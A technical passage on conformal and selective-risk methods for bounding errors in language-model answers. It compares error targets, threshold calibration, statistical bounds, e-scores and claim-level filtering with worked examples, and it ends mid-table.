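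Selective error and joint error are useful to different people. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose case the system has accepted. That patient wants to know the selective error, because the cases the system sent to a doctor don't affect the patient's risk. Someone judging the whole system may instead want the joint error, which is how often any case that enters the system ends in an undetected mistake. The choice of measure also affects which method of scoring confidence looks best. The paper compared 13 methods on six image data sets, and averaging joint error instead of selective error over all answer rates changed the ranking on five of them.

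Raising the threshold can never increase joint error or the any-error rate, because withholding more text cannot add a mistake. The other two targets are ratios, which can rise when the system removes a true claim. By its actual labels, the Aldane biography has two false claims out of five, a share of 40%. Removing the false claim about the medal lowers the share to 25%, but then removing the true claim about Edinburgh raises it to 33%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies the false-claim share as non-monotonic for this reason. Methods that require the error never to increase as the threshold rises must be modified to handle these targets.

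### Why silence counts as correct

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success for the any-error rate. The guarantee depends on this convention. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works with almost any definition of truth, but it requires that every reference supports the empty answer. A high enough threshold then removes all errors, so even a terrible model can meet the target. If an empty answer counted as an error, a model that is usually wrong could miss the target at every threshold.

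The convention makes the any-error rate a kind of joint error. Let N be the event that the system shows at least one claim, and S the event that all claims shown are true. As Rehman and Yeh write it,

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) · P(S given N).

If a system leaves 80% of its answers empty and half of the remaining 20% contain an error, then 10% of all answers contain an error. Empty answers count as error-free, so P(S), the probability that an answer contains no errors, is 80% + 10% = 90%, and the system meets a 10% limit on the any-error rate.

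A filter can meet a limit on the any-error rate largely by returning empty answers, because these count as passing. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered GPT-4o-mini's answers to 60 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with this limit set at 5%. On average, 96.43% of the test answers passed, but only 9.70% contained any text. The 3.57% that failed were therefore more than a third of the answers a user would have seen. (Averaging over the random splits of the data with equal weights gives a failure rate of 28% instead.) Tightening the limit from 20% to 5% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7%, but the share of those that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%. Almost all of the improvement in the overall pass rate therefore came from returning more empty answers.

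In their later experiment with GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the same tightening raised full support among non-empty answers from 78.1% to 89.1%, so filtering did make the visible text more reliable. The overall pass rate alone would not distinguish these two cases. Chen and colleagues propose separately reporting the share of non-empty answers and the any-error performance among those answers. They also consider an empty reply a failure when the reference text contains the answer.

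The false-claim share usually follows the same convention. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for filtering claims about images, assigns zero loss to a response when all its claims have been removed. It describes one of its guarantees as ensuring that at least 83% of retained claims are factual in expectation. But the average counts empty responses as fully factual, so the average for the remaining responses can be below 83%.

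Selective error is the exception, since it is undefined when the system answers nothing. But a system that rarely answers can have a very low selective error and still be useless. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore also guarantees a minimum answer rate and puts a lower bound on usefulness. If each answer is worth 1 and each refusal is worth −0.2, a system that answers 5% of questions has an average value of 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14, however accurate it is.

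### Matching the target to the use

A doctor who acts on a summary of a patient's history needs all of it to be right, so the any-error rate is the natural target, with the share of empty summaries reported beside it. But under this target a wrong dose and a wrong street name count equally, and a summary with ten false claims counts the same as a summary with one. Neither this target nor any of the others counts omissions, so removing a true statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin is not an error under any of them.

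When a user checks every claim from a research assistant before relying on it, each false claim wastes a few minutes, so the expected share of false claims is a reasonable measure of the waste. Limiting the chance that an answer contains any error would remove many useful leads. But an expected share of 10% could mean that every ten-claim answer has one false claim, or that one answer in ten is entirely false and the rest have no errors. A user who checks only a few claims per answer would probably want to know which of these is the case.

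The share also gives every answer equal weight, regardless of length. If one answer consists of a single false claim and another of 19 true ones, the average share is 50%, although only one of the 20 claims is false. Someone whose work grows with the number of claims may prefer the pooled figure of 5%.

Suppose instead that a model reads 10,000 case reports and enters a record in a database whenever the detector is confident enough. Analysts who use the database care about selective error, because only the entered records affect their results. A team that handles complaints about wrong records may care more about joint error, since a 1% limit allows at most 100 wrong records on average. If the system entered only 2,000 records, those 100 would be 5% of the database. Selective error doesn't account for the 8,000 reports the system left out. If they are mostly the complicated cases, conclusions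 drawn from the database can be wrong even when every record is right.

### What the probability runs over

All four targets are probabilities or averages over future questions. The threshold is also random, because it depends on which questions were drawn for the calibration set. The usual conformal guarantee averages over both the calibration set and the future questions. For the any-error rate, Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration set and the new question.

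A company will typically label one calibration set, fix one threshold, and use it for perhaps a million questions. Its error rate over those questions depends on the set it happened to draw, and can be above α even though the theorem is correct. (It can also be above α for particular topics, which is a separate problem with its own section.)

The achieved level is the share of future answers with no false claim above the threshold. If the questions are independent draws from one source, we can work out how much this level varies. Each calibration answer gets the score of its highest-scoring false claim, as in the first section. With n = 25 calibration answers and α = 0.20, the method sets the threshold just above the 21st smallest score, because 0.80 × 26 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. We can replace each score by its percentile among all the answers the model might give. Without ties, these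 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The achieved level therefore behaves like the 21st smallest of 25 random numbers between 0 and 1.

The achieved level follows a Beta(21, 5) distribution. In general, it follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this and shows that ties can only raise the level. Here the mean is 21/26, or about 0.81, and the standard deviation is about 0.076. The true any-error rate exceeds the promised 20% for about 42% of calibration sets, 30% for about 9%, and 40% for about 1%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the averaged guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives a low achieved level.

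Experiments show more variation than this, because researchers measure the level on a limited number of test answers. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution that accounts for chance in both the calibration and test samples. With 25 calibration and 25 test answers, the standard deviation is about 0.11 at α = 0.20 and 0.07 at α = 0.10. Mohri and Hashimoto, who split their data this way, observed a standard deviation of about 0.09.

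A stronger promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate with that set is at most α. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows when this promise holds. Let j be the number of the n calibration answers that still contain a false claim at the chosen threshold. The promise holds if a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most j with probability no greater than δ. For n = 25, α = 0.20 and δ = 0.10, this allows j = 2, whereas the averaged promise allows 4. The system therefore has to use the threshold that the averaged promise would set for a target of about 11.5%, and it will usually withhold more text as a result. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the target. Here that is 0.215, which is more than the 20% target itself, so the exact calculation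 is worth doing with so few labels.

More labels reduce the difference between the two promises, but slowly. At α = 0.20, the standard deviation falls from 0.076 with 25 calibration answers to 0.039 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. For a 10% target, the system needs at least 9 calibration answers before it can show anything under the averaged promise, and at least 22 under a promise with 90% confidence.

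The averaged promise may be enough for a firm that draws a fresh calibration set every week, since good and bad sets tend to balance out. A hospital that calibrates once has more reason to want the stronger promise. Lee and colleagues give the stronger promise for selective error, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give both for joint error.

Exchangeability is enough for the averaged promise, but the stronger promise relies on the Beta law, which requires independent draws. Questions from a shuffled list, as in the first section, are exchangeable but not independent. For example, if 25 of the 26 questions on a list form the calibration set and the model always answers the remaining question the same way, the error rate given that calibration set is either 0 or 100%.

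## Setting a threshold for answering or declining a question

An error rate is easiest to guarantee for a system that gives each question a single score, answers when the score is above a threshold, and declines otherwise. This setup suits short factual questions and longer answers that a user wants whole or not at all. The calibration set is then a list of scores, each labeled by whether the answer was right or wrong. The task is to pick a threshold from that list, and the right method depends on the error target.

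### Ranking the wrong answers

Joint error, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, is the easiest target. Give each calibration question a number V, which is the score if the model's answer was wrong and minus infinity if it was right. With threshold t, the system answers a question wrongly exactly when V > t. Split conformal prediction sorts the n calibration values, computes k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and sets t to the k-th smallest. (If k is larger than n, the system has to decline everything.)

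With 19 calibration questions and α = 10%, k is 18, so t is the second-largest value. Suppose the model got six of the 19 wrong, and those six answers had scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.60, 0.42 and 0.30. Then t is 0.88, and the system answers only when the score is above 0.88.

To prove that this works, add the new question's unknown value, Vₙ₊₁, to the list, and let t* be the k-th smallest of all n + 1 values. The new value is at or below t exactly when it is at or below t*. If it is above t, adding it leaves the k smallest values as they were, so t* = t and the new value is above t* as well. If it is at or below t, it takes a place among the k smallest of the longer list, so it can't be above t*. Now, at least k of the n + 1 values are at or below t*, by definition, and under exchangeability the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Therefore

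P(Vₙ₊₁ ≤ t) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and the joint error is at most α.

This does not limit selective error. If four of the 13 right answers in the example score above 0.88, the system gets one of its five answers wrong, or 20%.

### Conformal risk control

Some answers are only partly wrong. If a model lists the companies in a news article but misses one of eight, a loss between 0 and 1 describes the mistake better than a label of right or wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the ranking method to such losses. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on question i at threshold λ, with a loss of 0 if the system declines. The method requires that the loss never exceed some maximum B and never increase as λ rises.

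1. For each threshold λ, add up the losses on the n calibration questions.
2. Add B, as if the new question were going to turn out as badly as possible.
3. Divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α.

With 19 calibration questions, B = 1 and α = 10%, the losses can total at most 1, which allows one completely wrong answer or four answers that are each a quarter wrong. If every loss is 0 or 1, the method gives the same threshold as the ranking rule.

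The proof uses a threshold λ*, the lowest at which the average of all n + 1 losses, including the loss on the new question, is at most α. The real method can't see the new question's loss, so it assumes the largest possible one, which makes its threshold at least as high as λ*. Raising the threshold can't increase the loss, so the loss on the new question is no higher at the real threshold than at λ*. Because λ* depends only on the n + 1 questions as a group, not on which of them is new, exchangeability implies that the expected loss on the new question at λ* is the average over the group, which is at most α.

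The method also keeps the expected loss close to the allowed level, α. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, for independent draws and non-negative losses that don't tend to jump at any particular threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In a test on finding polyps in images of the gut, they set a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to narrow the remaining gap using e-values, explained below.

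### When a higher threshold raises the error

Conformal risk control does not work for selective error, because selective error is a ratio and can rise with the threshold. Suppose a detector gives only three different scores to 1,000 questions.

| Score | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 360 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 600 | 300 |

The top group might contain questions about popular misconceptions, which the model repeats very confidently. With a threshold of 0.85, the system answers 400 questions and gets 30 wrong, a selective error of 7.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves 40 answers, 12 of them wrong, so selective error rises to 30% while joint error falls from 3% to 1.2%.

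If losses can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, the proof above fails at the step from λ* to the higher threshold. Some threshold may then have a low loss on the calibration set by luck, and the method will select it. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the method's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum, B.

They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee, but it is useless for selective error. Requiring selective error to be at most α is the same as requiring the average loss to be at most zero, where each wrong answer given counts 1 − α, each right answer given counts −α, and each declined question counts 0. A high enough threshold declines every question, so the repair raises the loss for a right answer from −α to 0. Right answers then no longer offset wrong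 ones, and the method declines everything.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that monotonicity matters in the proof only because it makes the method stable, which roughly means that leaving out one example hardly changes the result. Any other source of stability also gives a guarantee. The more common solution for non-monotonic losses is to test thresholds one at a time.

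### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject. The steps for selective error are as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, state the hypothesis that its true selective error is above α.
3. Compute a p-value. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the probability that a system with a true error rate of α would make as few mistakes as the calibration set shows, or fewer.
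4. Reject hypotheses by a procedure that limits to δ the probability of even one false rejection. Every threshold whose hypothesis falls is certified.

The user can then choose any certified threshold, even after comparing them on the same data. Most people will want the lowest, which lets the model answer the most questions.

The simplest procedure for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing instead tests each threshold at the full level δ, in an order chosen beforehand, usually from high to low, and stops at the first failure. Suppose there are 200 calibration questions, with α = 10% and δ = 10%.

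| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 7 | 0.078 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 15 | 0.46 |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first three thresholds, so the system can answer 60% of questions. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.025 or less and certifies only the first threshold, so the system can answer only 20%. At the last threshold, 9.4% of the answers are wrong, which is below the target, but a system with a true error rate of 10% would have an error rate this low or lower 46% of the time.

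The proof for fixed-sequence testing is short and, as Kotte notes, doesn't need monotonicity. To certify any threshold whose true error is above α, the scan must certify the first such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

The order of the thresholds still affects how many the scan certifies. If two of the first 40 answers had been wrong, the first p-value would have been 0.22, and the scan would have stopped without certifying anything, even though the next two thresholds pass on their own. The scan can start at several places in the list if δ is divided among the starting points. This procedure gives the stronger of the two guarantees in the previous section, with confidence 1 − δ, so it requires independent draws.

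### Three bounds on one small case

When losses are graded, the exact binomial calculation in the table does not apply, and step 3 requires a more general bound. Kotte compares three such bounds. Suppose the system answers n = 100 calibration questions at some threshold, and we want an upper limit on the true error rate with 90% confidence (δ = 0.1). Let R and σ² be the mean and variance of the losses on those answers, and let ℓ = ln(2/δ), which is about 3.

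Hoeffding's bound uses only the average:

R + √(ℓ/2n).

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance, so it rewards losses that are nearly always the same, but it has an extra term for not knowing the variance in advance:

R + √(2σ²ℓ/n) + 7ℓ/(3(n − 1)).

A betting bound instead tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets, answer by answer, that the true error rate is below α. If the stake is 0.5 and α is 10%, each right answer multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and each wrong one by 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. So reaching 10 is enough to certify the threshold at δ = 0.1. After 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the gambler has about 36. The upper limit on the error rate is the smallest α at which the money reaches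 10.

| Method | Upper limit with 2 of 100 wrong | Upper limit with 20 of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14.2% | 32.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 12.5% | 36.9% |
| Betting, stake fixed at 0.5 | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| Exact binomial | 5.2% | 26.1% |

With 2 wrong answers and a 10% target error rate, the betting bound certifies the threshold, but the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds do not. With 20 wrong answers, the variance is much larger and the Bernstein bound is looser than the Hoeffding bound. The exact binomial limit is the lowest in both columns, so it is the best choice when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

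### What the bounds certify in practice

Kotte ran fixed-sequence tests for selective error, the average graded loss among answered questions, on six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight data sets covered finding names in text, short questions, multiple choice, and extracting data into JSON, a structured format. Kotte used four strict targets, from 5% to 20%, for each of 179 combinations of model, data set and detector score, for 716 configurations in total. The tests went down a grid of 200 thresholds, starting where the system answered at least 20 calibration questions.

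Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of the 716 configurations, empirical Bernstein in 72, and a betting bound with adjustable stakes in 80. Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did, and betting certified every one that Bernstein did. In the 51 that all three certified, the systems declined an average of 7.6% of questions with Hoeffding and 6.2% with betting. None of the certified systems exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, systems certified by betting exceeded their target in one of 409 cases, far below the 10% that δ allows.

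A better bound therefore helps, but even the best one, betting, failed to certify 89% of configurations. The task made a much bigger difference. Betting certified 72 of the 88 configurations where losses varied little, but only 8 of the 628 where they varied more. JSON extraction, with an average error of 3%, was easy to certify. On most other tasks, the models' error rates were well above the targets, so the systems had to decline many questions (the abstention floor from the earlier section), and the scores were often too poor to identify which ones to decline. On finding names, several scores had an AUROC close to 0.5. The best general score was the share of ten sampled outputs that agreed with the main one. Every configuration certified by combining scores could also be certified with a single score.

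These are small or older models, and a model that makes fewer errors would pass more often. Looser targets help too. At 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of the 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35, the same reversal as in the right-hand column of the table above. Betting was most useful when labels were scarce. With only a tenth of each data set for calibration, it certified 4.2% of configurations, against 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding. (All these tests drew the calibration and test questions from the same data set. Kotte's tests on new data sets come in a later section.)

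Yu and Liu get better results from the Bernstein bound by applying it to the average described earlier, in which wrong answers count 1 − α and right ones −α. On one image-labelling task, this let them certify answer rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding method could. On another task, the Hoeffding method did better.

### From pictures to free text

Guarantees on selective error for neural networks began with image classifiers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) sorted labelled images by the network's confidence and searched for a threshold by repeated halving. At each step they computed the exact binomial limit on selective error, giving each step an equal share of δ. Without a threshold, their network was right 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With a threshold set using about 5,000 labelled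 images, a target selective error of 1% and δ = 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the binary search may not find a suitable threshold, because selective error can rise with the threshold. But Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also reports an upper bound on the selective error at the threshold it chooses, so a user can see when that bound exceeds the target.

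Deciding whether a sentence gives the right answer is harder than checking a picture's label. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues needed such a judgement for both the detector score and the truth label. For the score, they had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once in its most probable wording and ten more times by random sampling, and then asked the same model how many of the ten agreed with the first answer. The prompt included the question, since two answers can be equivalent for one question and not for another. They then used conformal risk control to set the threshold for joint error. They also tried several bounds that hold with high probability. Empirical Bernstein did worst, as expected with right-or-wrong losses, and under the others the model declined about as often as it did under conformal risk control.

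To get the truth labels, they automatically compared the model's answers with reference answers. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, they counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the words in the reference. This rule made no mistakes on 100 pairs checked by hand. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, the model often explained its reasoning at length, and the same rule made 13 mistakes in 100. F1, a common measure of word overlap, made 45. So they had the model rate the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 10 and looked for a cut-off score for counting an answer as correct.

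They treated that cut-off as another threshold to calibrate. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as a match, and a higher cut-off can only make this rarer, so conformal risk control applies. A cut-off of 7 produced 4 mistakes in the 100 hand-checked pairs, which gives a limit of (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%. In expectation, the true error rate is therefore at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. That is a large margin compared with the 5% and 10% targets in their experiments. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 11.7% of the Temporal Sequences questions and had a measured joint error of 8.2%. On those questions, counting agreeing answers worked considerably better than using the probability the model assigned to its own text, while on TriviaQA the two worked about equally well.

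Lee and colleagues control selective error with high probability, using entailment to judge whether an answer is correct. An answer counts as correct if it entails the reference answer, written as a full sentence. If the reference is "Aldane was born in Leeds", the answer "Aldane came from Leeds, where she was born in her aunt's house" is correct, although an exact comparison of words would reject it. But an answer that gives the right birthplace and adds an invented medal also entails the reference and counts as correct, so the guarantee does not cover invented details like this.

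Their first method is Geifman and El-Yaniv's, applied with human entailment labels. These labels are expensive, so their second method adds answers labelled by an entailment classifier. A conformal threshold limits how often the classifier mislabels, and the final guarantee accounts for that limit. The second method can also combine several scores, each with its own threshold, which helps when no single score ranks the answers well.

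Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, first choose the share of questions the system should answer, such as 60%. They then rank the calibration questions by the model's uncertainty and set the threshold to guarantee that answer rate, which requires no truth labels. Their α is the share of questions declined, not an error rate. They also compute a lower limit on the accuracy of the answers given, which gives an upper limit on selective error.

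Suppose the model got 60 of 100 calibration questions right and the threshold keeps 50 of those 60. Their formula gives

(50/61) / (0.60 + 1/101) × 0.60 ≈ 81%.

The last factor, 0.60, should be the model's true accuracy, but the derivation uses its accuracy on the calibration set instead. With 100 questions, that figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 55%, the formula would give 74%. The result is therefore a sensible estimate of selective accuracy, but not a guaranteed minimum. In a test with Gemma 3 4B, accuracy did stay above the computed limit over a wide range of thresholds.

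The "geometry" in the title refers to a detector score that measures how strongly, and in which direction, the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. Across six data sets, the answers the system gave were right 75% of the time on average, more often than with the other scores Xu and colleagues tried.

Other work with "conformal abstention" in its title may control a different error rate. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies* (2025) trains a system to choose between giving one label, giving a set of possible labels and abstaining. Its guarantee limits how often the correct label is missing from the set. It does not limit selective error, and a user shown four labels that include the correct one still doesn't know which is correct.

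### Choosing α after seeing the answer

All of these methods require the user to choose α before the new answer arrives. But a user might set α = 10%, see that the answer's score is high enough to pass at 1%, and report a 1% error rate for it. Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026) explain in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* why this breaks the guarantee.

Define an answer's p-score as the smallest α at which the ranking method would show it. Take 99 calibration questions and a new one, and suppose the model gets exactly 50 of these 100 wrong, all with different scores. If the highest-scoring wrong answer is the new one, its p-score is 1/100. For the second-highest it is 2/100, and so on down to 50/100. Each is the new one with probability 1/100. For any α fixed in advance, the guarantee holds. But suppose the user always reports the p-score as α. We can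 measure the damage by the average of a ratio that is 1/α when the user sees a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With a fixed α, the guarantee is the same as saying that this average is at most 1. Here it is

(1/100) × (100/1 + 100/2 + … + 100/50) ≈ 4.5.

Dhillon and colleagues call the average ratio size distortion, and they replace the p-score with an e-score that keeps it at or below 1 however the user picks α. Let f be any positive number that is larger when an answer seems more likely to be right. Let Fᵢ equal f for a calibration question that the model got wrong, and 0 for one it got right. The e-score of the new answer is

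e = (f + F₁ + … + Fₙ) / ((n + 1) f),

and the user sees the answer only if e ≤ α. If that answer is wrong, then 1/α is at most 1/e, which is n + 1 times the new question's share of the total F₁ + … + Fₙ₊₁. By exchangeability, the new question's expected share is 1/(n + 1), so the ratio averages at most 1. The quantity 1/e is an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true (here, that the answer is wrong, with right answers counted as 0). The gambler's money in the betting bound is another.

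The drawback of e-scores is that the system shows fewer answers at a given α. Suppose that 50 of 99 calibration answers were wrong and that the detector had given each of those a probability of 0.5. Under the ranking method, new answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99 both have a p-score of 1%, because both rank above every wrong answer. If f is the odds of being right (4 and 99 for the two answers), their e-scores are 13.5% and 1.5%. A user with a 10% limit would see both answers under the ranking method but only the second under the e-score. If f is the probability itself, the e-scores are 32% and 26%, and the user sees neither. The guarantee holds for any f, but a poor choice can make it useless. By default, Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from three choices of f, which gives another valid e-value.

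Size distortion also implies only that at most 1% of all questions end with a wrong answer that the user has marked "1%". If the user marks just 2% of questions that way, half of those answers could be wrong.

Someone who only wants to choose between a few target error rates can list them in advance, say 5%, 10% and 20%, run Learn then Test for each with a third of δ, and pick one after seeing the answer. This works because all three sets of certified thresholds are valid with probability at least 1 − δ.

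## Removing single claims from a long answer

A biography with one wrong date is still useful once the date is removed. A system that can only answer or decline must discard the correct claims along with the wrong one, which loses a lot of correct information when answers are long. About 75% of the GPT-4 biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled contained at least one false claim. If at most 20% of questions may receive a biography with an error, a system that shows or withholds whole biographies must withhold at least 55% of them, even with a perfect detector of false claims. With the same detector, a system that could remove single claims could show the true part of nearly every biography.

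Mohri and Hashimoto call their method for removing single claims conformal factuality. Conformal prediction usually gives the user a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. For free text, such a set would be endless, so they instead treat a text as the set of all fuller accounts that imply it. "Aldane was a botanist, born in Leeds" covers every life story in which Ruth Aldane is a botanist born in Leeds, and it is true exactly when her real life story is one of them. Dropping the birthplace adds life stories that begin elsewhere. Removing claims therefore enlarges the set, and a filter that removes enough of them can reach any target probability 1 − α.

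### One number for each calibration answer

The method starts from a calibration set of n past answers, with a detector score and a truth label for every claim.

1. For each calibration answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or minus infinity if it has none.
2. Set the threshold by the ranking rule from the previous section: take the k-th smallest of the n numbers, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
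3. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and merge them into readable text.

Aldane's biography gets 0.81, the score of the wrong birth year. The thresholds that remove every false claim are exactly those above 0.81. The method needs no other information about this answer, so a labeller who checks claims from the highest score down could stop at the birth year without checking Edinburgh or the medal.

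Suppose there are 19 calibration answers. Seven contain no false claim, and the other twelve give 0.21, 0.33, 0.40, 0.49, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.96. With α = 0.10, k is 18, and the 18th smallest number is 0.91. If the claims in a new biography score 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.52, the user sees only the first two.

The text shown for the new biography contains a false claim exactly when the biography's highest-scoring false claim scores above 0.91, the 18th smallest calibration number. By the ranking argument in the previous section, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the calibration numbers. It exceeds 0.91 only if it ranks in the top two, so the any-error rate is 2/20, or 10%.

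If no two numbers are equal, the any-error rate also can't be more than 1/(n + 1) below α, as Mohri and Hashimoto prove. There is little slack in the method, then, and keeping more text at the same α mostly takes better scores. (The lower limit fails when the model is already good enough. GPT-4 made no errors in about 75% of its Natural Questions answers, so with α = 0.30 the threshold would be minus infinity and the any-error rate would stay near 25%.)

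Mohri and Hashimoto also keep a claim whose score equals the threshold. This is safe only if no two answers share a number, so they add a tiny random amount to each score to prevent ties.

### What the labels and the merging have to do

Besides exchangeability, the proof needs a labeller that marks each claim true or false and counts an empty text as true. The guarantee covers only what that labeller counts as an error, and labellers can disagree. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label the same 200 biography claims, and the students agreed on only 73% of them. The model gpt-5-nano, which labelled the claims in the experiments, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%, so it was about as good a labeller as either student. But an error rate held to 5% by one labeller's judgements may be higher by another's. If 10% of filtered texts contain a false claim that the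 labeller would accept, the share of texts with any false claim can be as high as 15% under a 5% limit.

Merging must also preserve the meaning of the surviving claims. If the merging model leaves out a claim, the text becomes less useful but no less true, so the risk is that the model adds one. Mohri and Hashimoto instructed GPT-4 to add nothing, but it sometimes did. One MATH problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 miscalculated the second term and answered 3i. The filter removed the wrong term and the wrong total, leaving two correct steps. When GPT-4 merged them, it added a line that substituted the two known values into the sum. The line was correct, but the detector had never scored it because nothing like it was in the original answer.

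One version of the method covers such additions. For each calibration answer, the labeller checks a text made from the top claim alone, then one merged from the top two, then the top three, and stops at the first wrong text. The method records the score of the last claim added to that text. The labeller has to read several versions of each answer, which is presumably why Mohri and Hashimoto labelled single claims instead.

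### Accepting some false claims

Some users would accept a long answer that is mostly right. For them, the filter could limit the share of false claims instead of forbidding all false claims, but that share rises when the filter removes a true claim, as it does here with the claim about Edinburgh.

| Claims shown from Aldane's biography | False-claim share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.40 | 60% |
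| All but the medal | 0.25 | 75% |
| All but the medal and Edinburgh | 0.33 | 67% |
| Botanist and Leeds | 0 | 100% |
| Botanist | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the user wants at least 70% of the claims shown to be true, and one calibration answer passes with four claims left, fails with three and passes again with two. The lowest threshold that passes is 0.40, which leaves four claims. If the method recorded 0.40 for this answer, it would treat all higher thresholds as safe. But the other calibration answers might raise the final threshold to 0.65, which leaves three claims and fails. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore record the lowest threshold above which the answer always passes, here 0.81. With a requirement of 65%, they would record 0.40, because the answer would then pass with three claims too.

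The rest of the method is the same, and the same proof gives the guarantee described earlier for any required fraction *a*. (The published corollary prints *a* where the rank formula needs α.) However, the method no longer ensures that it removes little more than it has to. For example, a threshold of 0.50 would also have met the requirement for Aldane's biography at *a* = 0.70, but the method counts it as a failure.

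Mohri and Hashimoto tried relaxing the requirement so that only a fraction *a* of the claims shown had to be true, with *a* = 0.7 on biographies, 0.9 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on MATH. They gained little, perhaps partly because some answers were short. At *a* = 0.9, one false claim is acceptable only if the system shows at least ten claims, so for shorter answers the relaxed requirement is the same as the strict one.

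*IntroConformal* limits the average false-claim share instead, using Learn then Test with Hoeffding's bound.

### The experiments with GPT-4

The original experiments used GPT-4 as it was in the winter of 2023–24 and scored claims using repeated answers. Removing about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On MATH, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth.

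These figures come from an old model and few questions. With 50 biographies, a rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. Still, they show that the filter could work on free text with very little labelling, and that it usually removed part of a long answer rather than all of it. At α = 0.20, most biographies lost around half their claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto's examples illustrate such a loss. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his career, books and teaching, but lost his birth date and a claim about award nominations. A biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost every claim. The prompt for merging biographies covered this case, and GPT-4 replied that it was uncertain about the details and recommended a search engine.

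When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and explained that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. Filtering removed that warning and left a short, correct biography of the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. A user who wanted the football player would get true claims about the wrong man.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried to even out how much the filter removes from each answer by replacing each claim's score with its rank within that answer. The filter then removes about the same share of every answer, good or bad, so it removes more on average.

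### Whether the remaining text answers the question

Chen and colleagues proposed measures that would detect both the John Estes problem and empty answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and 80 of the unfiltered answers contain enough correct information to settle the question. After filtering, 60 answers still have text. Of those 60, 54 have no false claim and 40 still settle the question.

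| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
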